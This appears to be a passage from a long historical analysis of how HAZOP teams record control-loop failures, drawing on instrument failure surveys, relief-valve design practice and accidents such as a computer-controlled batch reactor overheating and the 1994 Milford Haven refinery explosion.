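The Chemical Industries Association, the British industry's trade body, published the first formal guide to HAZOP in 1977. Lihou writes that it drew on a report by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI's Pharmaceuticals Division. ICI's newsletter lists a February 1976 report by the same two people as dealing particularly with small-scale and batch plants. Given the dates, this is probably the report Lihou means. If so, the guide drew substantially on batch work, even though the method began on continuous plants.

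Valves in a batch plant have to move at almost every step, so a stuck valve can cause trouble within minutes. Knowlton and Shipley therefore had good reason to think about stuck valves, but they may not have passed this on. Crawley says that by the 1980s teams tended to study batch processes as if they were continuous, even though each step needed its own guide words and parameters, and so they missed many possible outcomes.

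His description of those years also suggests why short entries caught on. Many chairpersons had only a few days' exposure to the method and recited the pairs of guide words and parameters in a staccato manner. Some applied every guide word to every parameter, even when the result was meaningless, and team members got so used to this that they objected when a chairperson left a pair out. The secretary was sometimes a non-technical person who wrote down the words without understanding the technology. Lihou adds that the handwritten records were tedious and that getting them typed accurately caused delays. Under these conditions, a team could hope to record little more than "LCV fails open". This is a guess about motive, and neither writer makes the connection.

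Lihou's own paper contains the first mention of a sticking valve. It lists common ways that HAZOPs had shown a plant could lose containment, including gas breaking through from a high-pressure separator because of "sticking of the level control valve". His data come from eight studies: four of chemical plants, three of offshore platforms and one of a water treatment plant. He had led HAZOPs for clients in all three industries.

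A separator of this kind holds liquid with gas above it. The level control valve lets the liquid out into equipment built for a lower pressure. If the valve sticks open and less liquid comes in, the vessel drains, and gas at full pressure follows the liquid through the valve. Lihou says designers should avoid such systems and, if they can't, must build the downstream vessel and pipework for the upstream pressure or fit a high-integrity protective system.

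He doesn't mention that the valve must stick *open*, presumably because any process engineer would know. He means that the valve is stuck, not that the controller's output has frozen. When a valve sticks, a healthy controller's output would go to one end of its range.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) published its own guide in 2000 and revised it in 2008 and 2015. Crawley describes how the editions came about. The first was meant to make HAZOPs consistent. It introduced a matrix of realistic pairs of parameters and guide words, which the leader prepares beforehand, and a uniform way to record each hazard and the protection against it. The second added a sample dialogue and a chapter on computer-controlled plants. A fatal accident on a batch process prompted the third, for which reviewers asked for more attention to process dynamics and to "safe holding positions", where part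 of a plant can wait after an upset.

A holding position is deliberate, so it isn't the same as "output frozen". But nearly fifty years after the Olefines V trial, the request for more on dynamics is a sign that experienced people still thought HAZOP teams paid too little attention to how a plant moves from one state to another. Crawley's account of the three editions doesn't mention a standard list of loop failures.

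The international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, has moved away from process plants. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued it in 2001 and replaced it with a new edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The new edition's worked examples include train protection, emergency planning, a piezo valve control system and a procedure for sounding horns in a train yard. IEC's marked-up contents list also shows an oil vaporizer, but with no page number, which suggests that the new edition dropped it. Primatech compared the two editions and found changes in terminology, which it doesn't expect to affect how process safety teams work. For instance, what process engineers call parameters were "elements" with "characteristics" in 2001 and became "properties" in 2016.

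| Date | Source | Wording | Where the failure is | Anything stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Lawley | LCV fails open; LCV fails shut | Valve | No |
| 1990 | Lihou | Level control valve sticks | Valve | Yes |
| 2008 | Feltoe | FC-1 fails high; FC-1 fails low | Transmitter | Only block valves and non-return valves |
| 2011 | New South Wales guidelines | Flow controller fault; jammed valve | Controller, and separately a valve | Yes, the valve |
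| 2023 | AIChE survey | Pressure regulator fails open | Valve | No |

These writers disagree about which part of the loop has failed, and none of the entries describes a controller output that stays at its last value. The sample is small, and most of it is British or Australasian. To date the frozen entry more precisely, a historian would have to compare the worked examples in successive editions of the books that taught the method, especially Kletz's *Hazop & Hazan* and the American Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*.

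### Did teams copy the hardware?

Pneumatic controllers tend to fail towards the ends of their range, so the record may simply describe the equipment. Lawley's table supports this only in part. He lists the same valve as failing open in one row and shut in another. A specification sheet gives a valve only one fail position, so he must have considered other faults as well, or not considered mechanisms at all.

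The equipment made both entries believable. An incident in ICI's 1977 newsletter shows how easily a loop could go to one end of its range without anything breaking. Furnaces A and B each had a temperature recorder-controller, mounted side by side on a panel with A on the left. Behind the panel, the junction box for B was on the left. The only label was tiny and close to the floor.

An instrument technician who had often tested the alarms came to test the one on furnace A. He put A's controller on manual, went behind the panel, opened B's box and disconnected a lead. This had the same effect as a burnt-out thermocouple. B's recorder showed a high temperature, its controller closed the fuel gas valve and furnace B tripped.

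Each loop was therefore briefly in a different one of the listed states. A's output was frozen because its controller was on manual, and B's had gone to the limit that closes the fuel valve. All the instruments were working. A team that had written "output closes fuel valve" for furnace B would have covered the event without foreseeing the mirror-image wiring. Such entries can cover events in which no part has broken, which a list of broken parts would miss, and the behaviour of the equipment is only part of the reason for writing them.

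### What the guide words ask for

The guide words explain the pair of entries much better. A team that applies "no" and then "more" to the flow in a pipe has to find a cause for each deviation. A control valve in the pipe can cause both, so the team records the valve twice, whatever its fail position, as Lawley did.

They do not account for "frozen", which fits a flow deviation only if the plant's draw changes. Some arithmetic on the tank shows how much depends on that change. Suppose again that it holds an hour's supply and is half full, and that a half-open inlet valve matches the plant's normal draw. If x is the valve opening from 0 to 1, and the normal draw is 1 unit a minute, then

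change in contents per minute = 2x − draw

The tank holds 30 units and has room for 30 more. It gains a unit a minute when the output is high (x = 1) and loses one a minute when the output is low. When the output is frozen at 50 percent, 2x equals 1, so the result depends entirely on what happens next in the plant.

| LC-1 output | Draw afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Overflows in 30 minutes |
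| Low | Normal | Empties in 30 minutes |
| Frozen at 50 percent | Normal | No change |
| Frozen at 50 percent | 10 percent below normal | Overflows in 5 hours |
| Frozen at 50 percent | 10 percent above normal | Empties in 5 hours |
| Frozen at 50 percent | Stops | Overflows in 30 minutes |
| Frozen at 95 percent | Stops | Overflows in about 16 minutes |

Guide words applied to a steady flow don't prompt a team to consider a change in draw. A frozen output can also be the more severe failure. If the output is frozen at 95 percent and the draw stops, the tank overflows sooner than it would with the output high and the plant running normally.

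A team could reach "frozen" with the classic guide words by choosing a different parameter. If the design intention is that LC-1 corrects the level, then "no correction" is a valid deviation, and a frozen output is its most obvious cause. Teams seldom do this because they apply the guide words to flow, pressure, temperature and level. Crawley complains that some parameters came up repeatedly whether or not they were relevant to the process. The IChemE guide of 2000 offered a wider choice of parameters, so the problem lies more with the parameters teams were used to than with the guide words.

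Batch studies lead more naturally to "stuck" as a deviation. Feltoe, who says he came to his method through them, writes that one way to find deviations in a batch process is to assume at each stage that each item is not in its desired state. Under this assumption, a valve that should open at step 4 is still shut, as it was at step 3, so the team finds the stuck valve without a special guide word. In a continuous plant, a control valve is already roughly in its desired state, so a team making the same assumption finds a valve that has moved. This would explain why continuous studies produced "open" and "shut" first, but it is an inference from Feltoe's account. When he moved to continuous plants, he listed loops as failing high or low and left "stuck" for other equipment.

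### What relief designers had already assumed

Engineers who size relief valves also treat a control valve as fully open or shut. Their main reference is API 521, the American Petroleum Institute's guide to pressure relief, first published in 1969. Under its modern editions, an engineer assumes that a control valve feeding a vessel may go fully open, whatever its fail position, and takes no credit for other controllers that might help. A valve designed to hold its position when it fails does not justify a smaller relief valve. The engineer has to consider it both open and closed, because nobody can predict where it will be when it fails.

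The reason is that a relief valve must pass the largest flow that could reach it. For a liquid, the flow through a control valve is roughly

flow = C × √(pressure drop / density)

where C is the valve's capacity at its current opening. C is largest when the valve is wide open. With the same liquid and the same pressures on either side, no partly open position can pass more, so a relief valve big enough for the open case is big enough for every frozen one. The engineer can leave "frozen" out without any loss.

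ICI's newsletter describes a storage tank with a 3-inch vent, just big enough to let air in while a pump emptied the tank at 30 cubic metres an hour. Someone connected a pump with a capacity of 65 cubic metres an hour, and nobody checked whether the vent could handle the largest flow. When the new pump ran, the tank collapsed inward. The operators were amazed that a vent of that size wasn't enough.

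HAZOP records show clear signs of relief design. Next to the entry "LCV fails open", Lawley asks for a check that the relief valve can handle an overfilled tank. Feltoe's debutaniser sheet lists "Vent sized for LCV fail open" as a safeguard, although the cause on that line is a level measurement that fails high. Feltoe also warns that new trim in a control valve (the internal parts that set its capacity) can undermine the sizing of a relief valve downstream. IChemE's teaching notes, *Identification of Hazards*, put HAZOP and the study of relief and blowdown at the same stage of design.

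But it is harder to show that HAZOP teams took the habit from relief engineers. API 521 came out a year after the Olefines V trial, and its modern editions aren't evidence of what ICI's engineers believed in 1968. Refineries had been sizing relief valves long before then, so the idea could well have been widely known. Some of Lawley's reasons for listing a shut valve, such as a reactor without feed and a pump that overheats, come from asking about "no flow" and have little to do with relief design.

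Relief design most convincingly explains why teams were satisfied with the extremes, output high and output low. An engineer used to sizing for the worst case will see no point in asking about a valve stuck at 60 percent. Relief design is therefore an unlikely source for "frozen", because it gives teams a good reason to leave that entry out. Sticking valves, batch sequences and equipment built to hold its last position are all more likely sources, but no document shows which of them it was.

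### When practitioners added to the list

Some study leaders thought the usual approach to control failures was not thorough enough. Lihou complained in 1990 that designers tended to add protective systems routinely, without considering how severe different control failures would be. He recommended borrowing from failure modes and effects analysis at the concept stage, before the detailed drawings exist. The designer would state how to control each cause of trouble and how those controls might fail.

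Crawley describes a more awkward case, in which the client asked the team at the end of a HAZOP to consider a pilot-operated relief valve as well. An inert-gas relay triggered the valve, and the fluid that triggered the relay could foul it. Guide words for the flow in a pipe were little help with a device whose parts acted on one another, so the facilitator had to invent a method during the meeting, a kind of leak-path analysis.

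Feltoe's 2008 proposal goes furthest, since it puts equipment failures ahead of the guide words. On the debutaniser sheet, the guide words add only three causes to his 14 failures, none of them an instrument failure: an operator who enters the wrong set point, a drain that is open or leaking, and a loss of feed.

The important addition is measurement offset, which Feltoe illustrates with a vessel that separates liquid from gas. A pump removes the liquid and a compressor takes the gas. The level controller sets the pump's speed. If the transmitter reads high, the controller holds the true level too low, and the pump may draw in gas, which can wreck its seal and start a fire. If the transmitter reads low, liquid may carry over into the compressor. A team that asks only whether the output has gone high, low or frozen could easily miss both hazards.

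Feltoe then asks the same questions about the protection. Many plants now have two level transmitters, one for control and one for the trips, in place of a transmitter and two switches. He considers this an improvement because operators can compare the two readings. But if the trip transmitter wrongly reads low, it may fail to trip the plant when the level is dangerously high, or may trip it when the level isn't low.

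Feltoe comes closest to "frozen" when he discusses switches. In his example, a pump draws steadily from a feed tank, and switches start and stop the refilling. If the low-level switch doesn't respond when the level falls, the pump runs dry. He calls this "fails on demand", which in effect means that the device stays in its old state when it should change. He estimates $3,000 of damage per failure and one failure every four years, or $750 a year, so a company that wants its money back within two years can justify spending about $1,500 on a fix. He applies "fails on demand" to switches and "stuck" to block valves and non-return valves, but never extends either term to a control loop.

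Feltoe adds the offset to the list of loop failures but still leaves out the frozen output. He writes that a conscientious team should identify the same issues with guide words alone, "But why wait?" He wants a better report from a team that gets tired, and his evidence is his own experience and feedback from clients, which he admits is subjective. The paper is therefore modest evidence that a short list leads teams to miss failures, and better evidence that at least one experienced leader wanted more written down than "valve open" and "valve shut". He concedes that starting from a list can inhibit lateral thinking, which is close to ICI's worry about checklists in 1977, but he doubts that a team does much of it after a few days of HAZOP.

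## How instruments were found to fail: evidence from failure surveys

Engineers began counting instrument faults on chemical plants at about the time ICI was developing HAZOP. Their surveys give good figures for how often transmitters, controllers and valves failed, but seldom record which way a fault drove the loop. They therefore don't establish whether most faults sent a loop high or low or left it frozen, so they can't show that the three-state record rests on plant experience as well as on equipment design.

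### Complaints from three works

Samuel Anyakora, a doctoral student at Loughborough University of Technology in England, wanted process computers to detect faults in their own instruments. He first had to know how instruments fail, but he found very little published about failures in chemical plants. For *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer* (1971), he collected records of about 9,500 instruments with a combined running time of about 4,500 years. Most were at a works that made heavy organic chemicals, and the rest were at an inorganic chemicals works and a glass works. He published the failure rates in *The Chemical Engineer* the same year, with G. F. M. Engel and his supervisor, F. P. Lees.

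Anyakora counted an instrument as faulty if it wasn't working to the process operator's satisfaction. He identified faults from the job sheets used to call out instrument fitters. At the organic chemicals works, he accepted an operator's statement that an instrument had failed unless the fitter positively showed otherwise. He counted a calibration error as a definite failure if it exceeded 2 percent of full scale, 2°C or 0.1 pH. He called smaller errors and unconfirmed suspicions "incidents". These made up 23 percent of the faults there, and his rates include them.

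This definition favours faults that operators notice. An operator might be quite satisfied for weeks with a transmitter stuck at a believable value.

| Item | Instrument-years | Faults | Faults per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level measurement, liquids | 193 | 327 | 1.70 |
| Pressure measurement | 88 | 124 | 1.41 |
| Flow measurement, liquids and gases | 943 | 1,069 | 1.14 |
| Control valve | 747 | 447 | 0.60 |
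| Temperature measurement, without pyrometers | 1,225 | 425 | 0.35 |
| Controller | 575 | 164 | 0.29 |
| Controller settings | 609 | 84 | 0.14 |

Contact with the process explains much of this order. At the organic chemicals works, control valves had 0.17 faults a year when handling clean fluids and 0.89 when handling dirty ones. For differential pressure transmitters, which measure flow or level from the difference between two pressures, the rates were 0.39 and 1.91. Controllers were mostly in clean control rooms. Anyakora couldn't separate pneumatic from electronic instruments in his data, but thought any difference was small compared with the effect of the surroundings.

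A level loop like the one on the tank has one transmitter, one controller and one valve. At these rates it would have 1.70 + 0.29 + 0.60 = 2.59 faults a year, or one every 20 weeks. About 66 percent would be in the level measurement, 23 percent in the valve and 11 percent in the controller. "LC-1 output high" therefore refers to the controller, the part of the loop least likely to be broken, although a broken transmitter can produce the same output.

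The rates also depend on what operators counted as a failure. Controllers at the inorganic works averaged 1.80 faults a year each, seven times the rate at the organic works. There were only 21 of them, most working with a control computer on critical loops, and Anyakora suspected that people there applied stricter standards.

### How many faults were high, low or frozen

Anyakora writes that most of the failures were "hard-over", meaning that the signal had gone to one end of its range. He inferred this from the operators' comments, reconstructing how the signals had probably behaved, and he gives no figures for high, low or frozen. His finding therefore supports the high and low entries less strongly than a count would.

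Of the 359 control valve faults Anyakora counted at the organic works, 23 were blockages and 53 were leaks. A blocked valve acts much like a shut one, so the three-state record covers it, but the record doesn't cover leaks. Anyakora doesn't classify the other 283 faults. The three states cover 85 percent of the valve faults if all 283 were valves stuck or driven to one end, and 6 percent if none were.

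An earlier survey by Anyakora is more helpful, although he could not publish it in detail under his agreement with the company. About half the valve failures at that works involved a sticking stem or a blocked body. Sticking was therefore a common fault some twenty years before Lihou mentioned a sticking level control valve in his HAZOP paper. Teams that listed only "valve open" and "valve shut" left out a fault that instrument fitters dealt with regularly.

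Blockages were even more common in impulse lines, the narrow pipes that carry process pressure to a transmitter. They accounted for 194 of 364 faults, and leaks for another 99. A blockage can trap the old pressure in the line and freeze the transmitter's signal. Operators reported a steam meter that kept giving a reading when there was no steam in the main, and a flow reading on a boiler that was off. But they also reported impulse-line faults that gave zero, full-scale or erratic readings, so some of the 194 blockages may not have frozen the signal.

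Anyakora prints 46 comments that operators made about control valves. A rough sort by wording gives the following.

| Operator's complaint | Comments |
|---|---|
| Valve stays shut or won't open | 6 |
| Valve stuck open | 1 |
| Valve sticks, jams or doesn't respond | 4 |
| Valve passes fluid when it should be shut | 6 |
| Leak | 5 |
| Hunting, jumpy or unsteady | 4 |
| Valve doesn't complete its stroke | 2 |
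| Too vague to tell, or only names a damaged or blocked part | 18 |

The first three rows fit the idea of open, shut or stuck. They hold 11 of the 28 comments that describe definite behaviour, or about 40 percent. This share is only illustrative, because Anyakora chose the comments to show how operators detect faults. The three-state record also has no entry for an oscillating loop, which was an everyday complaint. Six of his 25 comments on valve positioners describe a flow, level or valve that swings, hunts or cycles.

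His examples of faulty differential pressure transmitters don't look mostly hard-over either. Of the seven, one gave continuous full output and one read low. Two fluctuated, one gave incorrect readings, one stuck during calibration, and one had a hole in its diaphragm but no symptoms.

Some comments show how hard it is to trace a controller's output back to a fault. One controller was sending 20 psi, the full supply pressure, while the level in some caustic tanks was high. The fitter found a two-inch nail and bits of metal blocking the valve. A team could have recorded "output high", but the controller was apparently sending full pressure to move a valve that couldn't open or close properly. Another operator complained of a "controller output not changing value", the closest description in the thesis to "output frozen", but Anyakora lists it among the transmitter faults. A third thought that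 a valve had reversed its action, but the fault was again in the transmitter.

Doria and Jones (2000), in *Instrument Reliability*, reprint rates from the paper by Anyakora, Engel and Lees, but write that most instrument failures are incipient, developing slowly. This seems to contradict the earlier paper's finding that most failures were hard-over. Both could be right if a fault often begins as a small error and the operator calls the fitter only when the reading reaches an extreme. A survey based on job sheets would then miss the weeks of drift before the call.

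Anyakora notes that there was hardly any data on gradual failures, because it was harder to collect than data on sudden ones and the tests were slow and expensive. He cites an estimate that gradual failures make up 5 to 10 percent of the total in well-built electronic equipment, particularly where short-lived parts are replaced in advance. We can't assume that figure holds for a transmitter connected to a pipe of dirty liquid.

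The surveys give some support to "frozen" as a description of valves and transmitters, but they support "high" and "low" less than Anyakora's remark about hard-over failures suggests. They don't record how many controller outputs went high and how many went low. Anyakora's survey also came too late to have started the habit of using these terms, since its results appeared in 1971 and Fawcett and Mitchell ran their trial on Olefines V in 1968. Lees published a separate paper on failure modes in 1973, a year before Lawley's table, but Lawley didn't need a survey to come up with "fails open" and "fails shut".

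### The words that reached the data books

By 1971 the list of known measurement faults was longer than the list HAZOP teams used for loops. Anyakora describes the chart traces an operator might see: a normal signal, one at zero, one at full scale, one that is too noisy, one that cycles and one that drifts. His sketches also include a constant signal, which is the same fault as a frozen transmitter.

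Engineers later looked up failure rates in large collections. *PERD Where For Art Thou Failure Rate Data*, a paper on a reliability database run by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), names two of the usual ones: OREDA, which pools records from offshore oil and gas companies, and IEEE Std 500, an American manual written for nuclear power stations. The paper stresses the need to define failure modes, because companies can't combine their records if each means something different by "failed".

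IEEE Std 500 and CCPS's 1989 data book grade failures by severity, as catastrophic, degraded or incipient. OREDA has a similar scale, with "critical" at the top. In the CCPS book, the catastrophic failures of a transmitter include an output at zero or maximum and an output that doesn't change when the input does. These correspond to low, high and frozen. But the book also lists "high output" and "low output" as degraded failures, alongside erratic output. Here the terms describe a transmitter that still responds but reads wrongly, which is what Feltoe means by "fails high". A HAZOP team looking up a rate for "output high" could easily use the rate for the wrong failure.

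Current analyses of single components use nearly the same terms. A failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis is an FMEA of an instrument's parts in which the engineer also judges whether the instrument's self-tests would catch each failure. The Petro Solutions, a commercial engineering site, lists the results for a two-wire pressure transmitter. They include the three HAZOP states, as frozen output and current at the upper or lower limit, but also faults that HAZOPs usually leave out, which are drifting or erratic output and failures of diagnostics or communication.

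These lists show that "frozen" was a recognised failure for transmitters, and some HAZOP teams may have taken the word from the lists. If so, those teams applied it to the wrong signal, because a frozen transmitter signal seldom freezes the controller's output, as the arithmetic on integral action showed.

### Why a frozen signal is dangerous and undetected

Engineers who design emergency trips had a practical reason to separate frozen signals from high and low ones. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook on such systems, explains that how a trip fails matters as well as whether it works, which is all that matters for most equipment. Some faults shut the plant down needlessly, while others prevent a necessary shutdown.

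Suppose the tank has a second transmitter whose signal should stop the inflow when the tank is 90 percent full. The signal runs from 4 to 20 mA, so a half-full tank gives 12 mA. For the table, we assume the system checks only whether the current is in the valid range and raises an alarm if it isn't.

| Transmitter fault | High-level trip | Found by the range check? |
|---|---|---|
| Current goes above the valid range | Acts when it needn't | Yes |
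| Current goes below the valid range | Never acts | Yes |
| Signal frozen at 12 mA | Never acts | No |
| Signal drifts down | Acts late or never | No |
| Signal drifts up | Acts early | No |

A current below the valid range is dangerous for this high-level trip, but it sets off an alarm, so someone can repair the fault. A signal frozen at 12 mA is just as dangerous and looks like a healthy reading from a half-full tank, so analysts class it as dangerous and undetected. On a low-level trip, upward drift would be dangerous instead of downward drift, but a frozen signal would still be dangerous.

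The difference matters because an undetected fault lasts until somebody tests the trip. If the company tests it once a year, a fault that starts at a random moment lasts half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. If a technician repairs a detected fault in eight hours, the undetected one leaves the tank unprotected for about 550 times as long. Doria and Jones say more generally that an instrument that seems to work but measures wrongly can do more harm than one that has obviously failed.

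Anyakora proposed a way to catch some of these faults. A healthy measurement usually fluctuates a little, so a signal that stops fluctuating is suspicious. His computer kept a running mean and calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely recent readings scatter around it:

standard deviation = √(sum of (reading − mean)² / number of readings)

Five readings of 49.8, 50.3, 49.9, 50.1 and 49.9 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. If all five were exactly 50.0, the standard deviation would be zero. An alarm for high standard deviation would detect a noisy signal, and an alarm for low standard deviation would detect a frozen one. Anyakora found that the method worked on thermocouples in the laboratory. It needs a signal with some natural noise, so a heavily smoothed reading could set off the low alarm while the instrument was working properly.

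This kind of check tests the measurement. It could also test the controller's output, but a steady output is normal when the process is steady, and a frozen reading seldom freezes the output. The term "dangerous undetected" therefore applies mainly to transmitters and trips, and doesn't fit "LC-1 output frozen" well.

### The small share that belongs to controllers

Controllers appear to account for an even smaller share of failures in oil company records than they do in Anyakora's rates. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation Part 1/3* uses OREDA data on malfunctions of automated control and safety systems between 1981 and 2009 at plants belonging to ten international oil groups. Sensors accounted for 42 percent of the malfunctions, actuators such as valves for 50 percent, and the processing equipment between them for 8 percent.

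That 8 percent is close to the 11 percent calculated from Anyakora's rates for the controller in a level loop. Because the two collections are so different, finding a small share in both is fairly good evidence that process engineers were right to worry more about the ends of the loop than about the controller. It is also a good reason for HAZOP teams to describe loop failure in terms of transmitters and valves, as Feltoe and Lawley did.

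But the OREDA sample contained 987 models of sensor, 907 models of valve and only 10 models of control logic unit, so one unusually good or unreliable unit could greatly shift the result for processing. The percentages are also shares of failures, and a plant has many more sensors and valves than logic units, so they don't show that a logic unit fails less often than a valve. They also don't show what either does when it fails.

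The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation Part 2/3* repeats the 8 percent figure and makes clear that it refers to hardware. A single processing unit may also control many loops, so its failure can affect far more of the plant than one bad sensor, a difference that is lost when each failure is counted once.

### One rate for the whole loop

After a HAZOP, a company often takes the most serious scenarios into a layer of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies that by the probability that each protective layer fails. For a failed control loop, analysts commonly use 0.1 a year. If the tank's high-level alarm and the operator together fail to prevent an overflow one time in ten, then

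overflow frequency = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

or once in a hundred years.

The rate of 0.1 a year is a convention rather than a measurement of any particular loop. It is close to the lowest failure rate that HSE lets companies claim for an ordinary control system, which is 10⁻⁵ an hour, or 0.088 a year.

The 0.1 a year is also far below Anyakora's figures. A level loop with 2.59 faults a year would match it only if about one fault in 26 led to the accident in question. A loop in clean service, with the lower rates at the organic works, would have 0.39 + 0.26 + 0.17 = 0.82 faults a year, so about one in eight would have to lead to the accident. Those fractions are believable, because Anyakora's faults include leaking glands and small calibration errors, and instruments have changed since 1971. But the 0.1 depends heavily on which faults an analyst thinks are relevant, and no survey described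 here measured what fraction of faults are.

The analyst normally applies the whole rate to each scenario. The overflow gets 0.1 a year for "output high", and the dry pump gets another 0.1 for "output low". A more careful calculation for the overflow would be

frequency of cause = loop rate × (share high + share frozen × chance that the draw then falls)

where the last term is the chance that the draw falls far enough before anyone notices. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 percent of failures are high and 20 percent frozen, and that the draw falls in half of the frozen cases. The result is 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.05 a year. Using the full 0.1 doubles the estimate, which errs on the safe side.

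Another advantage of a single rate is that it can cover causes nobody wrote on the worksheet. For example, the 0.1 can include an overflow caused by a drifting transmitter. But if the team missed the overflow itself because they thought only of high, low and frozen, there is no scenario to apply the rate to.

HSE says designers should have considered an ordinary control system's failure modes as well as its failure rate where its failure would place demands on a safety system. Lees, in *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, had earlier described the most obvious result of instrument failure as a loop that moves in the dangerous direction. Knowing that a failure is in the dangerous direction is usually more useful to a safety engineer than knowing that it is "high" or "low", but someone still has to work out which of the two is dangerous.

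ICI wrote in an issue of its safety newsletter, republished by IChemE, that the most common cause of high temperature, pressure or level is a fault in the control system. ICI used this to argue that trips should be independent of controllers. The claim supports treating loop failure as an important cause of accidents, but in this passage ICI gives no counts and doesn't distinguish a broken controller from a bad measurement.

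### Faults with nothing to repair

Most of these figures come from equipment that someone reported or repaired, so a controller that computes a harmful output without breaking down may never enter the records. Anyakora excluded computer faults from his counts where he could. This was reasonable in a study of instruments, but it removed the cases most relevant to a controller whose behaviour depends on its program.

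His line for controller settings is a partial exception. It lists 84 faults, about half the 164 in the controllers themselves. A badly set controller can oscillate or respond too slowly without any broken part. These faults reached the job sheets because an operator was unhappy with the result, and their number suggests that such faults weren't rare even when the controller had only a few adjustments.

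The French accident records include more such cases, because the ministry studies accidents rather than repairs. It found 275 accidents in which the processing function failed, a function that includes the people supervising the plant from a control room. In 173 of them, the direct cause was an operator's monitoring error. The other 102 involved hardware or software components, and in over half of those the component malfunctioned without failing completely. The ministry attributes this partly to programming, which can make an automated system work incorrectly while it continues to run.

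These numbers aren't failure rates, since nobody knows how many similar systems ran without an accident. The ministry also warns that its summaries don't always identify the technical cause. The numbers still show why 8 percent is a poor estimate of how often the processing part of a loop causes trouble. The OREDA figure covers hardware, and a program can compute the wrong output on hardware that has no fault.

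## What computer-controlled plants showed: evidence from accidents and later review methods

When companies began using computers to control valves, they had accidents that the three-state record of high, low or frozen describes poorly. In one, a computer froze all its outputs, as it was programmed to do. In another, the control system showed a valve as open while it was shut. None of these accidents involved a learned controller, so the record was already a poor fit for some failures of conventional programs and wiring.

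### A reactor that froze on instruction

Trevor Kletz, the ICI engineer who wrote *Hazop & Hazan*, described the best-known case in the early 1980s. A computer controlled a batch reactor's catalyst valve and the flow of cooling water to the condenser that removed heat from the reactor. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave all its controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm.

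The computer had just added the catalyst and was about to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left everything as it was, with the cooling water still at a low flow. The operators investigated the gearbox and found that the signal was false, but by then the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve lifted and discharged the contents to the atmosphere.

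A HAZOP worksheet for the cooling water might well have contained a row for "less flow", with "controller output low or frozen" as the cause and "reactor overheats" as the consequence. That row would have been correct, but it would have treated the freeze as a breakdown of one loop, and the team would have looked for causes in that loop. In fact, a false signal from a gearbox led the program to freeze every output at once, so no other loop under the computer's control could compensate.

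The row also lacks a time. Some invented numbers show how much the time matters. The temperature changes at this rate:

change in temperature per minute = (heat produced − heat removed per minute) / heat that warms the contents by 1°C

Suppose it takes 20 megajoules to warm the contents by 1°C, which is roughly the figure for 10 tonnes of organic liquid. The condenser removes 200 kilowatts at the low water flow and 1,200 kilowatts at the high flow, and the reaction produces 1,000 kilowatts once the catalyst has been added.

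| When the computer freezes its outputs | Heat produced (kW) | Heat removed (kW) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it adds the catalyst | 0 | 200 | Falls 0.6°C a minute |
| After the catalyst, before the extra water | 1,000 | 200 | Rises 2.4°C a minute |
| After the extra water | 1,000 | 1,200 | Falls 0.6°C a minute |

If the reactor can safely warm by 30°C, the operators have 12.5 minutes to respond in the middle case. They would actually have less, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. In the other two cases, they have plenty of time to inspect the gearbox. "Output frozen" describes all three cases, so a team that writes it without naming the batch step records very little about the hazard.

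Margetts (1987), in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*, makes a related point about the small industrial computers that many plants had begun to use for emergency trips. In a batch process, the right way to shut down in an emergency depends on the state the process has reached, so a designer can't choose one safe position for each valve for the whole batch, as is usually possible with a spring-opposed valve on a continuous plant.

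Kletz also noticed that the instruction was ambiguous. Leaving the controlled variables as they were could mean keeping either the water flow or the temperature constant. A process engineer would take the controlled variable to be the temperature, which the computer would have had to hold by increasing the water flow, but a programmer might just as naturally take it to be the number that the computer sends to the valve. A short conversation could have settled this, and Kletz used incidents like this one to argue that the software engineer should attend the HAZOP.

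Aiken's control computers also held their last outputs after a fault, but ordinary controllers underneath them kept adjusting the valves. In the batch reactor, nothing underneath the computer was still controlling the temperature. That difference, along with the kind of process involved, made holding the last outputs far more dangerous in the reactor.

### The open valve that was shut

The second accident happened at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units that morning. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit, and operators shut down all the units of the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

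The operators tried to keep the cracker running. The outlet valve on one of its vessels, a debutaniser, had malfunctioned and was shut, but the control system showed it as open. A pump kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. On the way it reached the knock-out drum, which catches liquid so that only gas goes on to the flare. The flare system wasn't designed for so much liquid, and the drum's outlet pipe failed, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. These ignited 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

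A HAZOP team could have written the main row of this accident in advance:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level | Outlet valve fails shut | Vessel fills with liquid | High-level alarm; relief valve |

Twenty years before the Milford Haven accident, Lawley had recorded a level control valve that "fails shut". The row identifies the right valve and position, but it doesn't mention that the operators might believe the valve was open. A safeguard that depends on an operator is much less useful if the screen misleads the operator about the fault. AIChE's account of the chilled-water valve describes the same disagreement between screen and valve on a single reactor. The operator there lost seven minutes because of it, while the confusion at Milford Haven lasted for hours.

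Writing "LC output high" or "LC output low" would not have revealed this hazard. With the outlet valve jammed shut, a working level controller would signal it to open, so its output would agree with the false indication that the valve was open. To see the hazard, a team needs to record the command, the indicated position and the actual position separately, but the three-state record has room for only one of them.

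The relief valve in the last column let liquid leave the vessel through the relief system, as a relief designer would have intended, but the liquid then overwhelmed equipment farther along. When a worksheet covers one vessel at a time, reviewers can easily stop at "relief valve" and not follow the liquid into the flare system, which is on a different part of the drawing.

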